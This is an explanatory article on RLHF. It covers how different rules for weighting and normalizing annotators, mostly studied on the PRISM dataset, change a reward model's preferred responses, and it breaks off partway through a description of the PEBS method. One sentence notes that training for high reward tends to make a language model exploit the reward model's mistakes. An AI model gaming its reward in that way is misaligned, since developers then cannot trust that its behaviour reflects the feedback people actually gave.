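# How annotator weighting changes what aligned language models prefer

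## How does a reward model learn from many annotators?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn part of their behavior from human judgment. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then show people, called annotators, several answers to the same question, ask which one is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones the annotators picked. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A project may use a few dozen annotators or several thousand, and they disagree about subjects like abortion and religion but also about simpler things such as how long an answer should be.

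So every training run has some rule for how much each annotator counts, even when nobody chose it. Applying a different rule to the same feedback, with more weight for some annotators or countries and less for others, does not necessarily change which answers the trained model prefers. A preference that nearly everyone shares will survive most changes in weighting, and on close calls two models can differ even when they are trained on the same data with the same annotator weights.

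### From one judgment to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the process with an example from PRISM, the dataset that most experiments on annotator weights use. An annotator asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and that judgment becomes a preference pair, made up of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the other response $y^-$. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

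The next step is a reward model. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects rewards to choices:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

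Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response's chance rises to 73% if its reward is one point higher than the other's, and to 88% if it is two points higher. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

Training then looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $N$ preference pairs, that means making the pooled loss as small as possible:

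$$L_{\text{pooled}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_j^+) - r(x_j,y_j^-)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum when the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores the preferred response two points lower. The pairs that the reward model gets wrong therefore influence its training most.

In the last step, developers train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. They penalize it for moving too far from the starting model, because training for high reward tends to make a language model exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines a response's reward as how much more probable the language model makes that response than a frozen copy of the starting model does, and uses this reward in the same logistic loss. Both methods sum this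 loss over preference pairs, so changing how much each pair counts changes that sum.

### The annotator drops out of the loss

Each record in a dataset like PRISM contains the prompt, the two responses and a code for the annotator who judged them. As Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS*, the standard objective, the pooled loss above, does not use this code. Shuffling the codes at random across the dataset would therefore not change the trained reward model.

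Pooled training therefore fits the reward model as if one person had made every judgment. If half the annotators prefer a blunt answer and half prefer a cautious one, the Bradley-Terry model treats the split the same way it would treat one person who cannot decide. The fitted rewards are the same whether annotators disagree with each other or are each uncertain.

Ignoring who the annotators are is also different from counting them equally. Let $N_i$ be the number of pairs from annotator $i$, and $L_i$ the average loss on that annotator's pairs. Sorting the pooled sum by annotator gives

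$$L_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\, L_i$$

An annotator with 60 pairs carries four times the weight of an annotator with 15, for no better reason than having produced more pairs. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, replace this accidental weight with a chosen one, $w_i$:

$$L_{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If all the $w_i$ are equal, every annotator has the same influence. If some are larger, those annotators have more. Sana and colleagues divide by the total weight within each small batch of training pairs, so that changing the weights does not also change the overall size of the training steps. A clean reweighting experiment changes the $w_i$ and holds the data, the starting model and the settings fixed.

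Developers can also have the model represent each annotator instead of averaging over everyone. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches using PRISM data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One version was trained with ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs. The other was trained with a personalized form of DPO, which learns a short code for each annotator and places it in front of the prompt; half of the loss uses the annotator's own code and half uses a generic one. Two years after the original study, 530 of the PRISM annotators returned to compare the models without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained versions to the untuned model, and preferred the personalized version to the pooled one by only a small margin. On average, then, discarding annotators' identities reduced satisfaction only slightly. The experiment did not compare different annotator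 weights, though, and a pooled model with other weights might have pleased people about as much while preferring different answers.

### PRISM

Reweighting by age or country requires data on who made each judgment, which most public feedback datasets lack. The annotators in early feedback projects were also few and similar. In one Anthropic project, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the paid-research platform Prolific in November and December 2023.

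Each of the 1,500 recruits first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold live conversations with models, normally six each: two on any subject, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. The annotator wrote an opening prompt, received up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation. It gave two responses at each later turn, and the annotator rated both. This produced 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored responses.

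Kirk and colleagues asked Prolific for samples of 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Cyberattacks on the interface interrupted some sessions. Prolific recruited replacements, but the interrupted people also returned, so the samples grew to 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. Neither matched the census closely, so the team also marked smaller rebalanced subsets of 230 and 243 people. Even these miss the census shares of some groups by up to about 7 percentage points. The British subset has too few people over 65, and the American one has too many White people. Sample size is part of the reason, since matching the census with 300 people would have required 0.83 of a person from one group of young Black women.

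The two national samples tilt the whole dataset. By country of residence, the United States and the United Kingdom account for 48.4% of the 1,500 recruits. Region of birth gives a similar picture:

| Region of birth | Share | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5% | 338 |
| United Kingdom | 19.5% | 292 |
| Europe without the UK | 20.9% | 313 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9.7% | 146 |
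| Africa | 7.9% | 118 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 8.6% | 129 |
| Asia | 4.0% | 60 |
| Northern America without the US | 3.3% | 50 |
| Middle East | 3.3% | 50 |

Four other recruits came from elsewhere in Oceania or gave no country. The recruits were less varied than the regional labels imply. Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa, and of the 50 from the Middle East, 47 came from Israel. Nine recruits were born in India and four in China. Much of this follows from the recruiting rules. Prolific's workers had to be fluent in English and live in their country of birth, and every African worker on the platform who met both conditions lived in South Africa.

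Of the people PRISM recruited, 64.6% described themselves as White, 58.6% held a university degree, and half were under 35. Making Asian annotators count in proportion to Asia's population would mean giving extra weight to the judgments of at most 60 people. PRISM is still far broader than earlier feedback data, and Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on which group of annotators judged them.

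### How scores become preference pairs

PRISM contains scores, which each research team has to convert into preference pairs. Four scored responses to an opening prompt can give six pairs, and the two responses in a later turn can give one. If every opening turn had four responses and no scores tied, the 8,011 opening turns would give 48,066 pairs and the 19,161 later turns would give one each, for a total of 67,227. The actual maximum is lower because some scores tie and some models failed or took more than 30 seconds to reply.

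Seemingly minor filtering choices determine how many of these pairs are kept, so two papers that train on PRISM may share only part of their data. Sana and colleagues keep every pair with any gap in score, which gives 57,750 pairs from 1,394 annotators. Raj trains on 26,876 pairs from the 1,391 annotators with complete demographic data, less than half as many pairs and close to what one pair per turn would give. *P-GenRM* (2026) drops pairs with less than a 10% difference in quality. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) starts from all the pairs in each turn but keeps only the 723 annotators whose data suit personalization. *LoRe* (2025) keeps the 1,286 annotators with at least six conversations and splits them into two equal groups. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) has 1,029 annotators in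 its training set and holds back 15,754 pairs for testing, a median of 15 per annotator.

These choices also set weights, even if nobody deliberately reweights the data. Taking all six pairs from an opening turn makes that turn count six times as much as a later one, although the pairs contain much less information than six independent judgments, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Opening turns compare different models, while later turns compare two responses from the same model, which tend to be more alike and get closer scores. Keeping every pair, however small the gap in scores, also adds noise. A one-point difference on a slider without visible numbers may only reflect an unsteady hand, yet it counts as much in the loss as a 60-point difference. Sana and colleagues accept this noise to get more data.

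Annotators usually give the two responses in a pair clearly different scores. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the responses they chose average 81.7 points and the others 54.1. Annotators also differ in how generously they score. *PEARL* (2026) puts the standard deviation of their personal averages at 11.5 points. Because the same person gives both scores at the same moment, reducing the scores to a preference cancels out that person's generosity or harshness. It also discards the size of the gap, which recorded how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

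### Other datasets that record who the annotators are

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM because very few other datasets have the same features. Of the public datasets that *PEARL* compares, only PRISM combines a persistent ID for each annotator, information about that person, numerical ratings, and several responses to each prompt. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, has around 200,000 users but no information about them, and the median user contributed fewer than five votes.

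Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, is the dataset most similar to PRISM. It has almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from more than 3,000 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers generated the candidate responses to differ in the values they express. The dataset covers fewer countries than PRISM but has more comparisons from each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* uses a sample of 200 of its most active English-language annotators, who have a median of 225 pairs each, compared with an average of about 41 per annotator in the pairs that Sana and colleagues built from PRISM.

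DICES, from 2023, has a narrower scope. Its annotators judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe instead of choosing between responses. One part has 990 conversations and 173 annotators in the United States and India, and the other has 350 conversations and 123 annotators, all in the United States. Many annotators judged each conversation, which makes disagreement between groups easy to see, but the ratings would need some conversion before they could be used to train the kind of reward model described above.

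### Telling a real change from a rerun

Suppose a team trains one reward model on the pooled pairs and another on the same pairs with new annotator weights. The flip rate is the share of response pairs on which the two models prefer different responses. Some flips would occur even with the same weights, because training involves chance. A random seed is the number that sets chance elements such as the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the model's new last layer. Training noise is the difference between models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, and researchers estimate it by repeating a run with several seeds. If new weights flip 10% of the pairs and a rerun that changes only the seed flips 9%, the new weights have had almost no effect.

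## When does changing annotator weights change the preferred response?

Pooled training gives more weight to annotators who supply more pairs. In PRISM, the 1,394 annotators Raj analyzed each scored between 6 and 144 responses, depending on how many conversations they finished and how long they kept chatting.

### Four ways to weight the same feedback

A developer can choose the weights in several ways. As before, $N$ is the total number of pairs and $N_i$ is the number from annotator $i$. Let $n$ be the number of annotators, $C$ the number of countries, $n_c$ the number of annotators in annotator $i$'s country, and $q_c$ that country's share of the population the developer wants to match.

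| Rule | Annotator weight $w_i$ | Weight of each pair from annotator $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per pair (pooled training) | $N_i/N$ | $1/N$ |
| Equal per annotator | $1/n$ | $1/(n N_i)$ |
| Equal per country | $1/(C n_c)$ | $1/(C n_c N_i)$ |
| Matched to a population | $q_c/n_c$ | $q_c/(n_c N_i)$ |

Dividing by $N_i$ makes ten pairs from one person count as much as thirty from another. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice" and describe it as picking a person at random, then picking one of that person's pairs at random. To favor some people over others, they change the odds of picking each person, using weights from sortition, a lottery that selects representative panels.

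A looser version of the country rule gives each country the same total weight but counts all pairs within a country equally. The most active annotators then dominate their country's share.

Matching a population gets harder when several attributes matter at once. Korean election pollsters may use either cell weighting or raking, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) applies both methods to computer-generated survey respondents. Cell weighting sorts people into combinations of attributes, such as women in their thirties from Seoul, and sets a weight for each combination. Raking adjusts the weights for one attribute at a time and repeats until sex, age and region all match the population totals. It needs only the totals for each attribute, not the size of every combination.

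### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 annotators compare blunt answers, $y$, with cautious ones, $y'$. Country A's 60 annotators supply 10 pairs each and choose the blunt answer 70% of the time. Country B's 40 annotators supply 30 pairs each and choose it 35% of the time. Country A therefore supplies 600 pairs and country B 1,200, but each contributes 420 votes for the blunt answer. In the last row, country A makes up 20% of the target population.

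| Rule | Country A's share of the weight | Support for $y$ | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per pair | 33.3% | 46.7% | $y'$ |
| Equal per annotator | 60% | 56% | $y$ |
| Equal per country | 50% | 52.5% | $y$ |
| Matched to the population | 20% | 42% | $y'$ |

The preferred response changes twice down the table, although the annotators' answers are the same in every row. If country A has a share $s$ of the weight, support for the blunt answer is $0.35 + 0.35s$, which reaches 50% when $s$ is about 43%. The blunt answer wins under any rule that gives country A a larger share, and the cautious answer wins under any rule that gives it a smaller one.

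The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of a new rule's effect on support, which is the change in weight multiplied by the difference between the groups. Switching from weighting pairs equally to weighting annotators equally moves 26.7 points of weight to country A. The countries differ by 35 points, so support rises by 9.3 points. A 35-point difference is wide. If two countries differed by 10 points and a new rule moved 20 points of weight between them, support would move by 2 points, and the preferred response could change only where support was already between 48% and 52%.

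Weighting annotators by country has no effect on questions where the countries agree. Weighting has a similar limit in polling. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Such weights correct only the error that comes from having the wrong mix of regions, sexes and ages.

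### Why one half is the dividing line

The loss from the previous section explains why the winner changes at 50%. Take a single pair of responses, and let $p$ be the weighted share of judgments that favor $y$. If $d$ is the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $y'$, the loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The reward difference $d$ is therefore positive when the support $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. In the worked example, the four rules give reward differences of about −0.13, +0.24, +0.10 and −0.32.

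A real reward model cannot fit each pair separately, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that pooled training then has the same average effect as a lottery, under three assumptions. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the training prompts have the same mix as the prompts the model will later face. For each prompt, the lottery draws an annotator with probability equal to that annotator's share of the training data on that prompt, and follows that person's choice.

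The result depends on the data only through the share of judgments favoring each response to each prompt. Two datasets with the same shares produce models with the same average effect, even if different annotators made the judgments. If the prompts stay fixed, changing the annotator weights can affect the result only if it changes those shares.

The proof uses the same step as the single-pair case. At the lowest loss, the errors $\sigma(d) - p$ average to zero over prompts for each feature. Unless the model fits the shares perfectly, it may overestimate support on one prompt and underestimate it on another.

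With a good fit, reweighting changes a preference when it moves weighted support across one half, so near-ties change first. Cases on which everyone agrees never change. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even if a developer could choose separate weights for every prompt, the difference in reward between two responses would stay between the smallest and largest differences among individual annotators. If every annotator leans toward $y$, all those differences are positive, so the weighted difference is too. Similarly, if 90% of one country and 60% of another favor $y$, support stays between 60% and 90% under any weighting of the countries.

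*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how close two models must be for replacing one group of annotators with another to reverse their order. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Replacing the crowdworkers' judgments with the experts' typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and any two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. The ranking of the six models did not change, although the closest two were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, at least one would change position 86% of the time. This estimate assumes that the models' shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to check that properly.

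Equal weights also do not give annotators equal influence, because $p$ averages how often each annotator chooses a response. Suppose nine annotators choose $y$ 45% of the time and a tenth chooses it 95% of the time. Average support is exactly 50%, so one annotator with a strong preference offsets nine who slightly prefer the other response. Putting annotators' rewards on a common scale is one way to limit the influence of strong preferences.

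### Where the one-half rule fails

The rule is exact for two responses. With three or more, pairwise training can give the highest reward to a response that loses a direct vote against another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flexible enough reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of support a response gets against the others. Suppose people with 60% of the weight rank three responses $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, and people with the other 40% rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. Response $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 60 to 40, for an average of 60%. Response $b$ gets 40% against $a$ and 100% against $c$, for an average of 70%, so $b$ gets the higher reward. Response $a$ overtakes $b$ only when the first group has more than two thirds of the weight. This matters for PRISM, where most opening turns have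 four responses.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Each response's reward is a single number, so whatever the support, the rewards must tie at least one pair or rank it against the majority. Dong and colleagues show that a similar limit applies to DPO.

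A reward model with too few features may have to get some prompts wrong to get others right, and those mistakes could include a unanimous preference. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can make the reward respect unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities. Reweighting can therefore change the preferred response even when annotators agree, if the model fits poorly. The one-half rule excludes this for a model that fits well.

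### Policy training magnifies small differences

Training the language model on these rewards can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behavior. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the language model that strikes the best balance between high reward and staying close to the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

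Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors higher-reward responses. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split, so it gives a response with 56% support 56% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, a response's share falls from 73% to 27% when the reward difference moves from +0.1 to −0.1, which corresponds to a drop in annotator support from 52.5% to 47.5%.

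At this setting, the four rules in the worked example would produce the blunt answer 21%, 92%, 73% and 4% of the time. Equal weight per annotator and equal weight per country both prefer the blunt answer, but one would produce it 92% of the time and the other 73%. A flip rate would not show this difference.

A value of $\beta = 10$ is realistic. DPO multiplies its reward by a constant that corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the formula, and Sana and colleagues set that constant to 0.1 when they trained on PRISM. But the formula describes an ideal end point, and real training runs usually stop before reaching it.

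The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives $y$ nine times as often as $y'$, the same change in reward lowers the share of $y$ from 96% to 77%, so the language model still usually gives $y$ even though the reward model now prefers $y'$. Policy training also magnifies reward differences that come from chance, such as a new random seed, by exactly as much as those that come from new annotator weights.

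### Reweighting people also reweights topics

So far the prompts have stayed fixed while the weights changed. In PRISM they do not, because annotators wrote their own. As Jha points out, each PRISM conversation has a single annotator, so no two people judged the same pair of responses, and that annotator has all the weight on the prompt under every rule. Reweighting therefore changes how much each prompt counts but not the share of support for each response, and a preference can flip only because the model generalizes from other people's prompts. Reweighting also changes the mix of topics in training, which violates Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumption that training and later use have the same mix.

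Shifting weight between two countries' annotators can flip a model's general preference for blunt answers even if the two populations have identical tastes, because they may judge different prompts. Suppose that in both countries 80% of people want a blunt answer to a cooking question, and 20% want one to a political question. If 80% of the first country's prompts are about cooking and the rest about politics, and the proportions are reversed in the second, then 68% of the first country's judgments favor blunt answers, against 32% of the second's. This distortion would shrink with enough data, because a reward model receives the prompt along with the response and can learn separate preferences for each topic.

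Kirk and colleagues found that topics vary with identity in PRISM. They grouped the opening prompts by meaning, placing 70% of them in 22 topics, and tested whether an annotator's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic, after accounting for the type of conversation. About 11% of the relationships were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people wrote more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men, and older people wrote more about elections and travel than younger people. Annotators from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans, so a rule that gives Americans less weight also gives abortion less weight.

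Topics also affect which responses win. In Kirk and colleagues' rankings, the model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. Giving more weight to people who like a particular model also puts more of that model's responses into training, because both responses in a later turn come from the model the annotator scored highest at the start.

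Kirk and colleagues warned about this confound and partly controlled for it. They based their model rankings on a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 annotators, with equal numbers of each conversation type, though people still chose their own subjects within each type. They also found considerable overlap between groups. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% had at least as diverse a mix of authors as random sampling would produce. One cluster, which asked whether God exists, had seven religious and seven non-religious annotators. People still preferred different responses when the question was the same, so topics cannot explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

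A cleaner test needs data like MultiPref, where several people judge the same pairs. Shifting weight from its crowdworkers to its experts changes the share of support for each response without changing the prompts. But MultiPref groups annotators by expertise, so it provides little evidence about differences between countries.

### Uneven weights add noise

When a few annotators carry much of the weight, the result depends heavily on who those few people happened to be. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision:

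$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five annotators with equal weights have an effective sample size of 5. If four have a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 6, the effective sample size falls to $10^2/40$, or 2.5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the same formula to check weighted evaluations of language models. It also recommends reporting the largest single share of the weight, which is 60% in this example.

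In the worked example, 100 annotators have an effective sample size of 100 when they are weighted equally, 96 when the countries are weighted equally and 60 when the weights match the population. Pooled training gives 77, because country B's annotators each supply three times as many pairs. Replacing these accidental weights with equal ones therefore improves precision, while matching the population reduces it. The formula is approximate and covers only the loss from unequal weights. It ignores, for instance, that we learn more about a person from 30 pairs than from 10.

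These losses matter most for near-ties. If each annotator in the example had cast a single vote, the 52.5% support under equal country weights would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A different sample of 100 people from the same two countries could easily have put support below 50%.

Small groups make the problem much worse. Giving equal weight to PRISM's 338 recruits born in the United States and its four born in China would make each Chinese recruit count as much as about 85 Americans, and the 342 people would have an effective sample size of about 16. Sana and colleagues mention capping the largest weights to limit this concentration, though the weighted sample would then match the population less closely.

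## What does normalizing each annotator's rewards change?

When annotators' rewards are summed with equal weights, someone whose rewards run from −30 to 30 will usually outweigh someone whose rewards stay between −3 and 3. Normalization puts each annotator's rewards on a common scale before combining them, which is another way of choosing annotator weights. Whether that is fairer depends on what a wide spread means, which we can't determine from preference pairs.

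### Strong feelings and consistent choices look alike

One version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each annotator $i$ a consistency $c_i$, which is higher for people whose choices follow their rewards more closely:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(c_i\,[r_i(y) - r_i(y')]\big)$$

An annotator with a consistency of 1 who prefers $y$ by 2 points chooses it 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with a consistency of 2 who prefers it by 1 point. Collecting more comparisons will not separate the two, because the choices depend only on the product of consistency and reward difference. Developers usually set the consistency $c_i$ to 1 for everyone. As Freedman (2026) points out in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, the size of an annotator's fitted rewards then plays the role of consistency, so an annotator who seems to have strong preferences may only be careful. Liu and colleagues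 add that a single number per annotator is crude because it stays the same in every context.

Asking people the same question twice measures their consistency but not how much they care. In kidney allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyzed, 23% of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of the repeats. Someone who cares a little and answers carefully could be as consistent as someone who cares a lot and answers carelessly.

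Ratings may not be comparable between annotators even when everyone uses the same slider. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) note in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that one annotator may score everything between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale while another stays between 90 and 100. They draw on a proof by Craig Boutilier that averaging works if all annotators agree on which possible outcomes are best and worst and on the values of those two outcomes. Translation projects can come close to meeting this condition by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. An open conversation has no single best reply, so PRISM's slider does not guarantee that two people mean the same thing by 80.

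### Two common methods and an invented example

Z-scoring subtracts an annotator's average reward $m_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $s_i$, a measure of how widely that annotator's rewards spread. Range scaling maps the annotator's lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$z_i(y) = \frac{r_i(y) - m_i}{s_i}, \qquad u_i(y) = \frac{r_i(y) - \min r_i}{\max r_i - \min r_i}$$

In this invented example, one annotator favors response $x$ over response $y$ by 6 points, and that annotator's rewards have a spread of 10 and a range of 30 points. Two others each favor $y$ by 2 points, and their rewards have a spread of 2 and a range of 8 points.

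| Method | First annotator | Other two together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 6 for $x$ | 4 for $y$ | $x$ by 2 |
| Z-scored sum | 0.6 for $x$ | 2 for $y$ | $y$ by 1.4 |
| Range-scaled sum | 0.2 for $x$ | 0.5 for $y$ | $y$ by 0.3 |

Dividing each annotator's rewards by their spread $s_i$ gives that annotator a weight of $1/s_i$. The first annotator's share of the total weight falls from 33% in the raw sum to 9% after z-scoring. Response $x$ wins only if that share is above 25%. If all three annotators had the same spread, z-scoring would leave the winner unchanged. Subtracting each annotator's average doesn't change the result here, because it shifts that annotator's rewards for both responses by the same amount.

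Range scaling and z-scoring can also disagree. Suppose each of the other two annotators had rated 40 responses, one of which had a reward 20 points below the average of the rest. That response widens their range from 8 to 24, so range scaling now favors $x$ by 0.03. It raises their standard deviation only from 2 to about 3.7, so z-scoring still favors $y$ by about 0.5.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that z-scoring may not make annotators comparable if their scores do not follow a bell curve. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which trains a reward model to judge image edits, avoids z-scoring for that reason, since its annotators could only give whole scores from 1 to 5. It replaces each score with the share of that annotator's scores at or below it, then maps these percentiles onto a bell curve. This preserves each annotator's ranking but discards the size of the gaps between scores.

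The set of responses used to measure the spread matters too. *DARC* (2026) combines several reward models and z-scores each model's rewards separately for each prompt. If a developer did this to annotators' rewards with only two responses per prompt, each rated once, every annotator's gap between the two would come out the same size, however small it had been, so summing the rewards would amount to a majority vote.

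### When a wide spread is real

Normalization treats a wide spread in an annotator's rewards as a scoring habit. If the spread instead reflects how much people care, normalization amplifies the preferences of those who care least. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common kinds of reader. The first gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second reverses these rewards, giving 4 to the short summary and 0 to the long one. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0.

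Raw rewards add up to 4 for the long summary, 4 for the short one and 3 for the medium one. Pooled training picks the medium one, and Shirali and colleagues count this as a flaw because nobody strongly wants that summary. Z-scoring also picks the medium summary, with a total of about 0.63 against −0.31 for each of the others, because the third reader's mild preference now counts as much as the strong ones. Range scaling picks it too.

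### Why normalization needs annotator identities

Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number never changes how that person ranks responses, so any rule that uses only rankings ignores scale. In Freedman's system, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks the candidate responses and then votes. This removes the scale problem, but the choice of voting rule still matters. In a test with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century. With jurors from all three, they agreed on only one question of three.

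Rescaling one annotator's rewards can change the combined ranking, because the sum trades one person's points against another's. Choosing how to make that trade requires knowing which judgments came from the same person. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer $y$ by 1 point and 30% prefer $y'$ by 3 points. The average reward favors $y'$ by 0.2, but under the Bradley-Terry model annotators choose $y$ 52.6% of the time, so pooled training prefers $y$. A population in which everyone prefers $y$ by about 0.1 points would also choose it 52.6% of the time, so the two datasets look identical without annotator codes, even though the average reward favors $y$ in the second population.

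Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. But if a dataset links pairs of judgments by the same person, they show that a developer can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. If every type of annotator judges every pair, training can recover the average exactly. However, they prove that with more than three types, any direct training method like DPO that does so must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the preference pairs with the average.

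They tested the agreement-only version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three invented annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for pooled training. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These are averages over five seeds. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so all three types were already on a known common scale, which real preference data lack.

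### Pooled training already compresses strong preferences

Training a reward model on pooled pairs can rank responses differently from adding up raw rewards. In the three-annotator example, if the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the first annotator chooses $x$ almost every time and the other two each choose it 12% of the time. On average, $x$ is chosen 41% of the time, so the pooled reward model ranks $y$ above $x$, as the z-scored sum does.

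*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a general version. It assumes that an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the differences between responses follow a bell curve. Pooled training then weights each annotator by how variable that person's choices are, so it discounts people who choose consistently. In the paper's formula, this discount nearly cancels the effect of larger rewards, so decisive annotators still have influence, although the paper concludes that pooled training ignores the most decisive ones altogether. Compared with an annotator whose reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, someone with the same tastes and rewards ten times as large has only about 1.9 times the influence, and no increase in scale raises this above 2. For strong preferences, then, pooled training already does much of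 what normalization would do. An experiment that compares normalized sums only with raw sums would exaggerate how much normalization changes in practice.

Aouad and colleagues measured how often pooled training departs from the average reward. They used a language model to imitate 200 survey respondents judging 43,834 pairs of answers. With 200,000 training comparisons, the pooled reward model disagreed with the true average on about 13% of pairs, though some of that disagreement must come from limited training data. They also tried replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether each choice is predicted correctly. This reduced the disagreement to just under 8% without using annotator identities. A third method used identities to sort annotators into groups with separate reward models. It beat pooled training with two groups but got worse with three or five.

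### PEBS: a slope and an offset for every annotator

Raj's PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, is the most detailed attempt to correct annotator scales on PRISM. It starts with a single reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pooled preference pairs. It then predicts the score $s_i$ that annotator $i$ will give a response from the shared reward $\hat r$:

$$s_i(y) = a_i\, \hat r(y) + b_i + \text{error}$$

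The slope $a_i$ is how many points the annotator adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset $b_i$ is the annotator's baseline. Fitting both to each person separately makes the estimates noisy, because many annotators gave only a few scores. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate toward the population mean, a step called shrinkage. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

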